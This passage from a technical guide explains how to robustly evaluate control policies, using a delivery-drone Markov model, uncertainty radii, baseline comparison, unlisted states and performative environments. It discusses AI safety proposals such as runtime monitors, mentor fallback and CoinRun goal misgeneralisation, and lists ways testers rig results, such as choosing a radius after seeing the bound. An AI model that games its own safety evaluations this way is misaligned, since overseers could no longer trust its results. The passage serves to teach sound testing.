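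The failure may still be a product of the simulator. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, warn that simulated failures often do not occur on the real system, and that scenarios may look safe in simulation but fail in reality. Their method tests a few scenarios on both systems and uses the differences to correct the simulator's predictions for similar scenarios. It then selects new tests that are likely to fail and differ from those already tried. With the same number of tests on the target system, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. For the drone, this would mean flying it in a few of the simulated gusts, under controlled conditions, before redesigning the policy around them.

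## Judging the result: margins and comparison policies

The tester should report the worst-case bound for a range of radii, because the choice of radius often depends partly on someone's judgement about simulator error. The drone meets its 5% limit with a radius of 0.02, where its worst-case crash probability is 4.43%, but fails with a radius of 0.03, where the probability is 5.61%. If the report gives only one of these results, a reader who would have chosen a different radius can't tell what the result would have been.

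### The bound at every radius

If both states have the same total variation radius r, the two worst-case equations combine into

x = (0.019 + 1.09r) / (0.919 + 0.09r).

| Radius | Worst crash probability from Cruise | Visits to each state that justify the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07% | – |
| 0.01 | 3.25% | 27,400 |
| 0.02 | 4.43% | 6,850 |
| 0.0248 | 5.00% | 4,450 |
| 0.03 | 5.61% | 3,050 |
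| 0.05 | 7.96% | 1,100 |

The last column uses the L1 data bound at 95% confidence. The drone's margin, the largest radius at which it still meets its requirement, is 0.0248. About 4,450 visits to each state would justify that radius, so the operator's 6,850 are more than enough. The same margin means that the drone stays within its limit if effects missing from the simulator occur on no more than about one step in 40.

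In a larger model, the tester can find the margin by bisection, because each set contains all the smaller ones and so the bound never falls as the radius grows. Ten evaluations locate the margin to within about a thousandth of the range searched.

Using one radius for every state can hide where the policy is fragile. If the Degraded row is exactly right, the drone passes up to a radius of 0.027 in Cruise. If the Cruise row is exactly right, it passes up to 0.315 in Degraded, even though the crash probability there could then rise from 10% to over 41%. More flight data from Degraded would therefore do little to change the result.

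### A rival policy with less data

Suppose a supplier offers a rival policy. From Cruise, it delivers with probability 0.92, degrades with probability 0.075 and crashes with probability 0.005. In Degraded, the rival acts exactly like the current policy, so the two share that row and its radius of 0.02. The rival has flown far fewer flights, and its data include only about 1,100 visits to Cruise, so its radius there is 0.05.

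| Policy | Radius at Cruise | Nominal crash probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.02 | 2.07% | 4.43% |
| Rival | 0.05 | 1.34% | 6.85% |

The rival has a lower nominal crash probability than the current policy but a worse guarantee. With equal radii in both states, its margin is 0.0319, larger than the current policy's 0.0248, because the lower crash probability leaves more room for error. But the rival's data allow an error in Cruise that is larger than its margin, so comparing the two margins alone would miss the weaker guarantee. The tester has to compare each policy's margin with the radius that its own data support.

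The rival's failure is mainly a reason to collect more data. If its estimates stayed the same, the rival would pass with about 2,560 visits to Cruise, and with about 3,650 visits its bound would beat the current policy's.

The comparison also depends on the shape of the set. With the interval limits described earlier, the rival's bound is 2.68% and the current policy's is 2.65%, almost a tie. The total variation set lets the rival's direct crash probability rise from 0.5% to 5.5%. At that rate, 1,100 visits would produce about 60 crashes, but the records contain only five or six. The tester should use the same shape for both policies and choose it before seeing either bound.

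### The best attainable bound

When a policy fails, robust planning shows whether any other policy could have passed. It adds a choice of action to the recursion for a fixed policy. For a crash probability, each step of robust value iteration computes

v(s) = min over actions a of max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)v(s′),

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed rows for action a in state s. The program finds the worst row for each action, then picks the action whose worst row does the least damage. Grand-Clément shows that this simple comparison is enough for sa-rectangular sets. If errors for different actions in a state are linked, the best policy may have to randomise, so each step must search over mixtures of actions.

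Suppose the drone could always slow down when damaged, which would lower its nominal crash probability from Degraded to 7.5%. With a radius of 0.02, and starting from the current policy's worst-case values, the first step compares

- 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.0443 = 15.9% for the current behaviour
- 0.095 + 0.905 × 0.0443 = 13.5% for slowing down.

It chooses slowing down, and further sweeps reduce the bound from Cruise to 4.20%.

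Always slowing down raises the margin from 0.0248 to 0.0268. At a radius between these two values, a failure is due to the learned policy. Above 0.0268, no policy that uses these actions can guarantee the 5% limit, so either the set is too wide or the task is too hard.

Grand-Clément proves that for convex, compact rectangular sets, the optimum is the same whether the policy or the model is chosen first. If no policy can guarantee the requirement, the set therefore contains a single model in which every policy fails, even one designed with full knowledge of that model. At a radius of 0.03, this model gives a 4% chance of crashing directly from Cruise and a 10.5% chance from Degraded even when the drone slows down. The best policy in this model still crashes on 5.4% of trips. If engineers find the model credible, the task is too hard as it stands; otherwise, the set is too wide.

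To prove that no policy can pass, the tester should start the sweeps from 0, so that every intermediate figure is an underestimate. At a radius of 0.03, the figure from Cruise exceeds 5% on the third sweep, so the tester can stop.

Wiesemann's *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the value of a comparison policy with the cartpole task mentioned earlier. A policy planned on a grid of 50,625 states kept the pole up for an average of 32.67 seconds per run. On a coarser grid of 10,000 states, ordinary planning averaged 2.45 seconds and robust planning averaged 15.77. Someone who saw only the 2.45-second result might have blamed the coarse model, although the same model could support a policy that lasted six times as long. These averages do not guarantee anything about the worst case.

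### Comparing a new policy with the one in use

An operator who already has a policy may mainly want to know whether a new one is at least as good. The usual test compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, object that these two cases can come from different models, although both policies would face the same world. They propose computing

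min over P in 𝒫 of [ R(π, P) − R(π_B, P) ],

where π_B is the baseline, meaning the policy in use. If the result is positive, the new policy is better in every model of the set.

In their example, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a state where the model is exact. Both policies then enter an uncertain state and act identically there. The usual test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, +10, so it rejects the new policy even though that policy is better by exactly 1 under any one model.

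The same effect can occur with the drone. Suppose the tester knows both policies' Cruise rows exactly, but the crash probability from Degraded could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. The current policy then crashes on 1.59% to 4.86% of trips and the rival on 0.94% to 3.66%. The usual test rejects the rival because its worst case, 3.66%, is higher than the current policy's best case, 1.59%. The same test would reject the current policy if it were compared with itself. Comparing the two policies at each possible crash probability shows that the rival is always better, by at least 0.64 percentage points.

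Pairing helps less when the uncertainty lies where the policies differ. In Cruise, with the original radii of 0.02 and 0.05, the rival could be up to 5.86 points worse in a paired comparison and up to 6.16 points worse in the usual one.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the paired comparison is NP-hard, even when both policies are fixed and the uncertainty set is rectangular. The adversary can't just pick the worst row in each state, because a row that harms the new policy may harm the baseline just as much. If the policies share only a few uncertain rows, the tester can try a range of values for those rows and use ordinary robust evaluation for the rest, as in the drone example.

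For larger problems, Petrik and colleagues propose treating the baseline's transitions as exactly known. This makes the baseline's return a constant and reduces the problem to ordinary robust planning. They argue that the baseline usually generated most of the data, and that errors in shared transitions often affect both policies alike. But the smaller set of models that remains may exclude the true one, so the guarantee is no longer strict. For the drone, fixing the crash probability from Degraded at 10% gives an improvement of 0.73 points, more than the 0.64 the operator can count on.

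The shortcut worked well in their experiments. In a simulation of customers using a website, with results averaged over 40 runs, planning as if the model were exact could produce policies much worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The shortcut kept the baseline's actions where the model was poor and changed them only where the model was good. It also did best in most cases in a simulation of energy trading with a battery, although those results average only five runs.

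### Two cancer screening guidelines

In *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, Goh, Bayati and colleagues used robust evaluation to compare two guidelines for colorectal cancer screening, a stool test every year and a colonoscopy every ten years. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that comparing existing guidelines only requires evaluating fixed policies. Goh and colleagues' model followed people from age 50 and had more than 15,000 states. They took intervals for the accuracy of each test from clinical studies and computed the best and worst values of each outcome.

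| Outcome per person, discounted at 3% a year | Yearly stool test | Colonoscopy every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2,324 ($2,043 to $2,621) | $3,875 ($3,833 to $3,926) |
| Remaining years of life | 19.150 (19.142 to 19.153) | 19.143 (19.140 to 19.145) |
| Cost per year of life | $122 ($107 to $137) | $202 ($200 to $205) |

The stool test costs $1,212 less in its worst case than colonoscopy does in its best case. Petrik and colleagues consider this usual kind of comparison too strict, so a paired comparison could only have strengthened the conclusion about cost. The ranges for years of life overlap, so a paired comparison might have shown a difference that is not visible in the separate ranges.

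The comparison also depends on the choice of outcome. Doctors would diagnose early-stage cancer in 1,270 to 1,896 of every 100,000 people under the stool-test guideline, and in 938 to 1,062 under the colonoscopy guideline. Colonoscopy is better on this measure for every model in the set, because it finds more growths before they turn into cancer.

Goh and colleagues also examined an assumption that the intervals don't cover. Their main model treats repeated stool tests as independent, but the test may miss some growths every time. In the extreme case where a growth missed once is always missed, the stool test costs at most $172 per year of life, still below colonoscopy's best figure of $200.

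Each of the original intervals had 95% confidence only on its own, so Goh and colleagues widened them to reach 95% for the whole model. With the wider intervals, the stool test remained more cost-effective as long as no more than about 70% of growths were invisible to repeated tests. The only study they found of this percentage suggested about 74% for large growths, so the conclusion under the wider intervals may not hold in practice.

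The set also left out errors in how the disease develops. The computed range for people who receive no screening has zero width, which means the disease progression rates stayed fixed.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

The margin also appears in info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty. An info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate, lets the possible error grow without a known upper limit, and selects the option that meets its requirement up to the largest error. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes ecologists who plot "robustness curves", which show how guaranteed performance falls as uncertainty grows, much like the table of radii above. Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics*, a list of info-gap papers, includes a 2013 method for Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions.

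Moshe Sniedovich, a long-standing critic of the theory, objects that the margin measures robustness only near the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong, so performance near it may be weak evidence of performance in the real world.

A second rival policy for the drone illustrates the objection. It crashes directly from Cruise with probability 0.02, but it handles damage well and crashes from Degraded with probability only 0.01. Its margin is 0.0227, slightly smaller than the current policy's 0.0248. Suppose the simulator has left out icing, and the true probability of entering Degraded is 0.40 instead of 0.09. The current policy then crashes on 7.8% of trips and fails despite its larger margin, while the second rival crashes on 4.0% and passes.

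Defenders reply that the estimate is the best information available, so it helps to know how wrong it can be before the decision becomes unacceptable. The error must also be limited somehow, since every policy fails if the adversary can choose any model. Ben-Haim has presented theorems in which the more robust option is more likely to meet its requirement than the option that looks best under the estimate. The icing example shows that this link between margin and success can't hold for every kind of error.

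In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), Hayes, Barry and colleagues criticise analysts for bringing plausibility into their use of the results in an ad hoc way that conflicts with the theory's core premise (passage reproduced in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, 2013). An analyst who calls a margin large enough has assumed some limit on plausible error, although the theory's starting premise is that no such limit is known.

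The criticism gives testers a reason to state that limit and provide evidence for it. The drone's 6,850 visits support a radius of 0.02, so a margin of 0.0248 is informative if deployment conditions match the records. A margin around a simulator that nobody has compared with real flights is much weaker evidence. The tester can then repeat the calculation around several very different nominal models, such as simulators with and without heavy icing. The current policy has no margin around the icing model because it already fails there.

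### Signs of a bad test

A radius just below the policy's margin, with no derivation from data, suggests that someone chose it after seeing the result. Small changes in method can turn a failure into a pass. For example, with 4,000 visits to each state, the drone's bound is 5.16% at 95% confidence and 4.96% at 90%. Changing the shape of the set can have a larger effect. The tester should write down the confidence level, the shape and the rule for the radius before computing any bound. The tester should also not keep adding flights until the policy passes, unless the confidence calculation accounts for repeated looks at the data.

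A bound can also be vacuous, meaning it would be about equally bad for any policy. With 100 visits to each state, the radius is 0.166 and the drone's bound is 21.4%. The bound for the policy that always slows down is barely lower, at 21.2%. When the tested policy's bound is close to the best attainable one and both are far above the limit, the result reflects the lack of data.

A test can also be too weak. To check for this, the tester can plant a serious fault and see whether the policy still passes. If it does, a pass for the real policy is weak evidence that it is safe. For example, suppose the tester raises the probability that the drone crashes when Degraded from 10% to 30%. In the nominal model, the faulty policy crashes on only 3.9% of trips and still passes. With a radius of 0.02, its bound is 6.3%, so it fails the robust evaluation.

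If the worst-case model combines conditions that cannot occur on the same trip, the bound is probably too pessimistic. The set of transition models is probably too narrow if the worst-case model doesn't change the transitions that engineers worry about, such as crashes on the way home.

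## Events and states the model leaves out

Engineers who inspect a worst-case model can notice that it leaves out a crash on the way home, because Returning and Crashed are both on the list of states, but they can't notice a missing state this way. Grand-Clément's method, like the others described so far, defines the ambiguity set over one fixed list of states. No model in the set gives any probability to an outcome outside that list, however large the radius.

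The drone's list of states contains Cruise, Degraded, Delivered and Crashed, but a real drone might also tangle in a kite string or land on the wrong roof with the parcel still attached. Even research on "unknown" environments usually assumes the list is known. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an "unknown MDP" as one whose probabilities are unknown but whose possible next states after each action are known.

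### What each omission requires

| What the model gets wrong | Drone example | Sets that can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of a listed outcome | Cruise leads to a crash 3% of the time instead of 1% | Any shape with a large enough radius |
| A listed outcome that looks impossible | A returning drone crashes, although the records contain no such crash | Total variation, Wasserstein, Burg entropy, chi-square divided by p, and intervals with an upper limit above 0 |
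| An outcome nobody listed | A kite string stops the rotors | None, unless the tester adds an outcome for it |
| A hidden variable that links one step to later ones | A cracked rotor stays cracked | A rectangular set that contains the row for every value of the variable |

A hidden variable makes the process depend on its history, because earlier steps carry information about the variable that the current state does not. Suppose a fifth of the drones have a cracked rotor, which the log does not record. Those drones crash from Degraded 30% of the time and the others 5%, so the crash rate in the log is about 10%. A total variation radius of 0.02 allows a crash probability of at most 12%, which excludes the 30% for cracked drones.

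A radius of 0.20 in Degraded would include them. The bound would then be valid, because a rectangular set lets the row differ from visit to visit, but it would rise from 4.43% to 6.1%, above the drone's 5% limit. Adding the crack to the state gives a tighter bound. If inspections showed which rotors were cracked, and the two crash probabilities from Degraded were exact, the bound for the whole fleet would be 4.2%.

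### One outcome for everything else

A tester can account for events that nobody has thought of by adding a single catch-all outcome, Unlisted, and giving it the worst possible score. For a crash probability that score is 1, the same as for Crashed, so the bound holds whatever follows the unlisted event.

The nominal probability of Unlisted is 0. With a total variation radius of 0.02, the adversary can move 0.02 of probability from Delivered to either Unlisted or Crashed. Both moves do the same damage, so the bound stays at 4.43%. It now covers any unlisted events whose combined probability per step is at most 0.02, provided no other error uses any of this 0.02. If the true crash probability from Cruise is 2.5% instead of 1%, that error uses 0.015 and leaves only 0.005 for unlisted events. A Kullback–Leibler set can't include Unlisted unless the tester first gives it some nominal probability.

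If the recorded flights took place under deployment conditions, the radius for sampling error already covers unlisted events. Because Crashed and Unlisted have the same score, the tester can count them as one outcome, and 6,850 visits to each state are still enough. Counting them separately would raise the requirement for Cruise to about 7,910 visits.

Events that can happen only in deployment need a separate allowance. Sampling error accounts for 0.02 of the drone's 0.0248 margin, which leaves 0.0048, so the drone stays within its limit if such events occur on no more than about one step in 210.

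Economists have a similar device. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a decision maker who suspects that her model of cause and effect is incomplete. She gives each action a some probability ξ(a) of leading to an outcome she can't foresee, and gives all such outcomes one value, v*. The action is then worth

ξ(a)v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × its expected value in her current model.

Setting v* to the worst value gives the catch-all. Because ξ depends on the action, a tester would give rarely tried actions a larger allowance. For example, slowing down in Degraded lowers the drone's chance of an immediate crash from 10% to 7.5%. If operators have hardly ever tried it, the larger allowance could cancel this gain, since an unforeseen failure 2.7% of the time would be enough.

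The catch-all for events and states the model leaves out is only as bad as the worst outcome on the tester's scale. If that scale is crash probability, a drone that falls into a crowd counts the same as one that falls into an empty field.

### What a clean record proves

The tester still needs a limit on how often unlisted events happen. If none occurred in 6,850 visits, the tester can be 95% confident that their rate is at most

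1 − 0.05^(1/6,850) ≈ 0.00044 per step.

A delivery takes the drone 1.19 steps on average, so this rate adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the crash risk of a trip. For a system that runs for 10,000 steps, however, the same rate permits a failure in about 99% of runs. To limit failures to 5% of those runs, the rate would have to be about five in a million, and supporting that rate would take about 584,000 visits without an unlisted event. No finite number of visits can lower the limit on the rate to zero, as with the hovering drone that might never land.

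*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arithmetic in its proposal for AI systems with quantified safety guarantees. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in that model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.00044 and n = 10,000, this lower bound is about 1%.

The count also depends on how the software logs observations. If it assigns each one to the nearest listed state, it will record a drone caught in a kite string as Degraded, and the log will show no unlisted events even if there were many.

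Data gathered outside deployment conditions can't bound how often unseen events will occur in deployment. Data from summer flights, for example, can't bound the rate of events that happen only in winter, and a simulator can't produce an event that nobody programmed.

### Learning about new states on arrival

Some researchers have studied systems that extend their own lists. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) describes a decision maker who doesn't know all the available actions and can spend a step exploring for new ones. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) explains that success depends on the probability of finding a new action on try t, given that one exists and all earlier tries failed. If this probability is 1/(t + 1), the decision maker is certain to find the action eventually. If it is 1/(t + 1)², there is a 50% chance of never finding it. Test flights can have the same problem, because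 a long run without surprises may mean that the remaining surprises have become harder to find.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study unknown states in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. They present their work as the first model of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, although the 2014 work had already dropped the assumption of complete knowledge. Their learning program starts with a complete list of actions but an incomplete list of states, and plays T episodes of H steps each. When it enters a state not on the list, it adds the state and sets its initial value to the average value of the known states.

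Starting from the average works because the learning algorithm is optimistic by design, with initial values that must be at least as high as the true ones so that it keeps trying an option until there is evidence against it. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state. They call this the "homeland condition", and they show that starting from a fixed fraction of the average could break the guarantee.

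Under this condition and a further assumption about transitions, they prove that the program very probably discovers every state within √T episodes. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy for the full list, is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The last term is the price of starting with an incomplete list. The average loss per episode still shrinks towards zero, and computing time and memory grow at the same rates as for the original algorithm.

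The assumption about transitions is very strong. Every state must be able to follow every other state, after any action, with probability at least

1 − (δ/3)^(1/(H√T)),

where δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. With δ = 0.05, 10 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, this minimum is 0.41%, so the world can contain at most 244 states. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per step would meet the assumption only if the program played about 170 billion episodes. The assumption also rules out permanent states, such as Crashed.

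A tester can't use the averaging rule as a safety bound. The rule would give an unlisted state a 7% chance of a crash, the average of the nominal crash probabilities from Cruise and Degraded, while the catch-all gives it 100%. The program also learns how dangerous a state is by entering it, and the theorem limits the total reward lost but not the harm from any one visit.

### Pessimism with a mentor

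Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, treat anything unprecedented as potentially disastrous because designers can't define every bad outcome in a complex environment. They argue that the robust methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui don't solve this problem, because those methods need approximate transition probabilities everywhere, and obtaining them means observing every failure state the policy is supposed to avoid. This criticism is right for states the model leaves out, but overstated for states it lists, since a total variation set can include a crash that nobody has recorded.

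Their agent starts with a broad, countable class of world models. Each model predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far, so the agent needs no list of states. Every model has a prior probability, which the agent updates as it acts. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. If four models have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, it keeps the first three. It then plans for the best worst-case return over those models. This is robust planning with an ambiguity set that changes as evidence arrives.

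Such an agent would avoid trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor's expected return in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case return by more than a random amount, or if the agent's worst-case return is zero.

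The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of one particular model. This model matches the true world until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, it makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can favour the true model over it. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps it. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case return of zero, and the agent either chooses something else or defers to the mentor. In effect, the class contains a separate catch-all for every event that its models can detect, including events the designers never thought of.

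The theorem assumes that the true world is in the class, and that a program within the class's limits on time and memory can recognise E. It also doesn't rule out the mentor causing E. The required β can be very close to 1. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. At β = 0.95, the formula gives no guarantee about events for which w is 5% or less.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. But these results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no figure for how long they take. The computation is intractable except for very simple classes of models.

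The theorem is about building a new agent, so a tester can't use it to certify a policy that another company has already trained. The tester can still ask for a similar fallback, in which the policy hands over control in unfamiliar situations, and include the handovers in the evaluation.

The difficulty is recognising those situations. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent call a mentor, who took over for the rest of the level.

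Several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Two simpler rules did better. Under one, the agent asked for help when even the policy's most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which mostly caught runs that had gone on too long. Plaut notes that waiting works only because pursuing the wrong goal in CoinRun does no harm, so it would not help a drone that has only seconds to react.

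### Can a learned model supply the list?

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include every possible future effect relevant to the safety requirement, with conservative approximations where feasible. They grade world models from 0 to 5. Trained black-box simulators are at level 1, causal models that experts have fully audited at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws at level 4. Level 5 uses no world model, because the system has to be safe in every possible world.

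Engineers can write transition models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but probably not for people or economies, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce some of them. They acknowledge that learned models are often confidently wrong in novel situations, and suggest keeping a probability distribution over many candidate models. This helps with an event only if at least one candidate includes it.

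*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes extending the model during use. When an agent meets something new, a language model describes the new conditions in a small program that model checkers such as PRISM can read. A verifier checks the program against the requirement and returns any counterexamples, and the language model uses them to revise the program. The agent then acts on the result, collects more observations and repeats the process. The proposal also includes rewards derived from formal requirements, verification during learning, and running estimates of how far to trust each part of the model.

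In Delgrange's example of a possible failure, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier that checks only the model would approve the route, since the model contains no forklifts. The robot is protected only if the system also tracks how little data it has about the shortcut and marks the route as uncertified. Delgrange accepts that no world model can anticipate every new configuration of an open world. The full loop is a research proposal, and Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that verification may be too slow for repeated revision.

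A language model could be useful sooner for suggesting states. The tester can ask it what might happen to a delivery drone, add the plausible answers as outcomes, and keep the catch-all for the rest. The tester can then check the list against incidents reported after the language model's training ended. If the list contains 54 of 60 such incidents, it missed a tenth of them, which is evidence that the catch-all still needs a substantial allowance. The check provides little evidence about how well the list covers kinds of incident that have not happened yet.

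Critics doubt that world models can support strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, objects that someone still has to show that a world model matches a partly unknown reality. He would rather spend the time working directly through possible threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson uses the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software.

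*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. This is a good answer where a tester can put a bound on the effects of events without listing their causes. A bound on the sideways force on a drone covers gusts, birds and kite strings, as long as none of them pushes harder than that. The answer is weaker for events that act in a way the model does not describe, such as a false delivery address.

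The reply also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model during use and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. A monitor can test whether the model is right, which the guarantee depends on. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. If a monitor and a safe fallback handled 90% of unlisted events, the earlier rate of 0.00044 would fall to 0.000044, and the share of 10,000-step runs that could fail would drop from 99% to 35%. Testers could estimate the actual percentage of events handled by introducing faults that they had kept secret from the monitor's designers.

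Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. It expanded work on modelling and verification tools instead. In May 2026, Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The tools are meant to handle infinite state spaces, ordinary probabilities, and "Knightian" uncertainty, for which no probabilities are available.

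The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where code defines most of the states that matter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Its designers would still need to list what the code leaves out, such as faulty hardware or an administrator who gives away a password.

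## Environments that change or react to the policy

Even if the list of states is complete, the probabilities of moving between them can change after the test. Some changes are seasonal, such as ice in winter. Others happen because people or animals adapt, as when crows learn to attack drones. Using a policy can also change its environment.

Suppose freezing fog doubles the drone's chance of degrading in winter, from 9% to 18%. The true Cruise row then lies 0.09 from the estimate in total variation, far outside the tested radius of 0.02. The real crash probability, 3.34%, is below both the 5% limit and the 4.43% bound, but the test no longer guarantees this. If the tester widens the Cruise radius to 0.09 to cover winter, the bound rises to 12.0%, because the adversary can assign the whole 0.09 to crashes instead of degradation. A separate test on winter records, with the usual radius of 0.02,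 gives a bound of 6.1%, which still exceeds the 5% limit but describes winter much better.

### When use changes the world

The policy's own effect on the environment is harder to test in advance because it appears only once the policy is in use. Suppose drones sometimes collide, so that the chance of crashing directly from Cruise is 0.6% plus 0.04 percentage points for every drone in the district. The operator tests with ten drones and correctly measures 1.0%. After release, 100 drones fly in the district, so the chance of a direct crash rises to 4.6%, and 6.0% of trips end in a crash. The true row is now 0.036 from the estimate, and more data from the ten-drone trial would only shrink the uncertainty set around the wrong row.

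In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study policies that change their own environment. They note that recommender systems change who uses a platform and how they use it, and that self-driving cars may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. P_π denotes the transition model that results once policy π is in use. The tester needs R(π, P_π), but records from an earlier policy or a smaller trial come from a different model.

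If the tester can defend a limit on the distance between the two models, they can add that limit to the radius. After sampling error, 0.0048 of the drone's margin remains, which is enough for 12 more drones at 0.04% (0.0004) each.

Mandal and colleagues assume such a limit in the form of a smooth response. A small change in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action changes the transition probabilities by at most a constant, ε_p, times as much. They then prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable policy, meaning one that is optimal in the environment it creates. The proof requires a penalty in the training objective whose weight exceeds

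12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and ε_r limits how strongly rewards respond. With ten states, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and ε_p = 0.001, the weight must exceed about 190,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total reward is at most 10, so the penalty would overwhelm the task.

A stable policy may not be good either. In an example from the same paper, actions a and b give rewards of ½ − εθ and ½ + εθ, where θ is how often the policy chooses a. Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Choosing a a quarter of the time gives ½ + ε/8, because choosing a raises the reward for b. An operator who retrains until the policy stops changing has therefore not shown that it performs well, and still has to test whether it is safe.

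The smoothness assumption may also be false. Mandal (2026) argues in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to verify and that other actors' best responses are often discontinuous. Mandal instead sets a limit, ε_P, on how much the transition model can differ between policies, and allows sudden jumps within that limit. Mandal also allows the operator to draw a policy at random for each episode, and measures instability by how much more reward the best alternative policy would have earned in the environments that the deployed policies created.

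Mandal's algorithm reduces this gap to the order of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. When the learner sees only trajectories from its own deployments, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below the order of γε_P/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the first expression is 100 times the second, so the size of the unavoidable loss remains uncertain. Without a limit on the range, Mandal guarantees only that small changes to the policy would not improve it.

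A range is also easier to use than a smoothness constant. If aviation rules cap the district at 40 drones, engineers can estimate the worst congestion possible under that cap without knowing how congestion builds up.

### How quickly the model can move

A rectangular bound already covers a transition model that changes at every step, as long as it stays within the uncertainty set. But a set wide enough for a whole year's weather allows January ice and July thunderstorms on the same 20-minute flight. The resulting bound may be too high for any policy to pass.

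Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, make the same objection. They describe the environment by a parameter vector ψ, such as a pendulum's mass and rod length, and limit its movement:

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L.

Some environments change gradually, as when a rod wears down or traffic slowly shifts. To model this, the calculation adds the changing parameter ψ to the state and lets the adversary change it by at most L at each step. Robust value iteration still converges. Zouitine and colleagues note that an optimal policy may need memory if it cannot observe ψ. This is a problem for planning, but a tester can still evaluate a fixed policy.

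In the earlier wind example, still air made icing more likely and gusts made a damaged drone more likely to crash. If wind strength ranges from 0 to 1 and can change by at most L per step, the worst case has calmer air in Cruise and stronger wind in Degraded, with the two wind strengths as far apart as L allows.

| Largest change in wind per step | Worst crash probability from Cruise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.45% |
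| 0.1 | 3.62% |
| 0.2 | 3.80% |
| 0.5 | 4.37% |
| 1 (no limit) | 5.37% |

The drone passes as long as the wind changes by less than about 0.81 of its range per step. Weather records could support such a limit, L, but no small L is defensible for a rival company that can reprogram its drones overnight. In simulated robot-control tasks, policies that Zouitine and colleagues trained against slow changes outperformed those from earlier robust methods when the disturbances changed slowly. This is evidence about training, so the tester still has to justify L.

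### When the boundary of the test is wrong

A language-model agent's environment includes software, people and other agents, any of which may change or react to the agent. In 2026, two companies found that they had been wrong about where their test environments ended.

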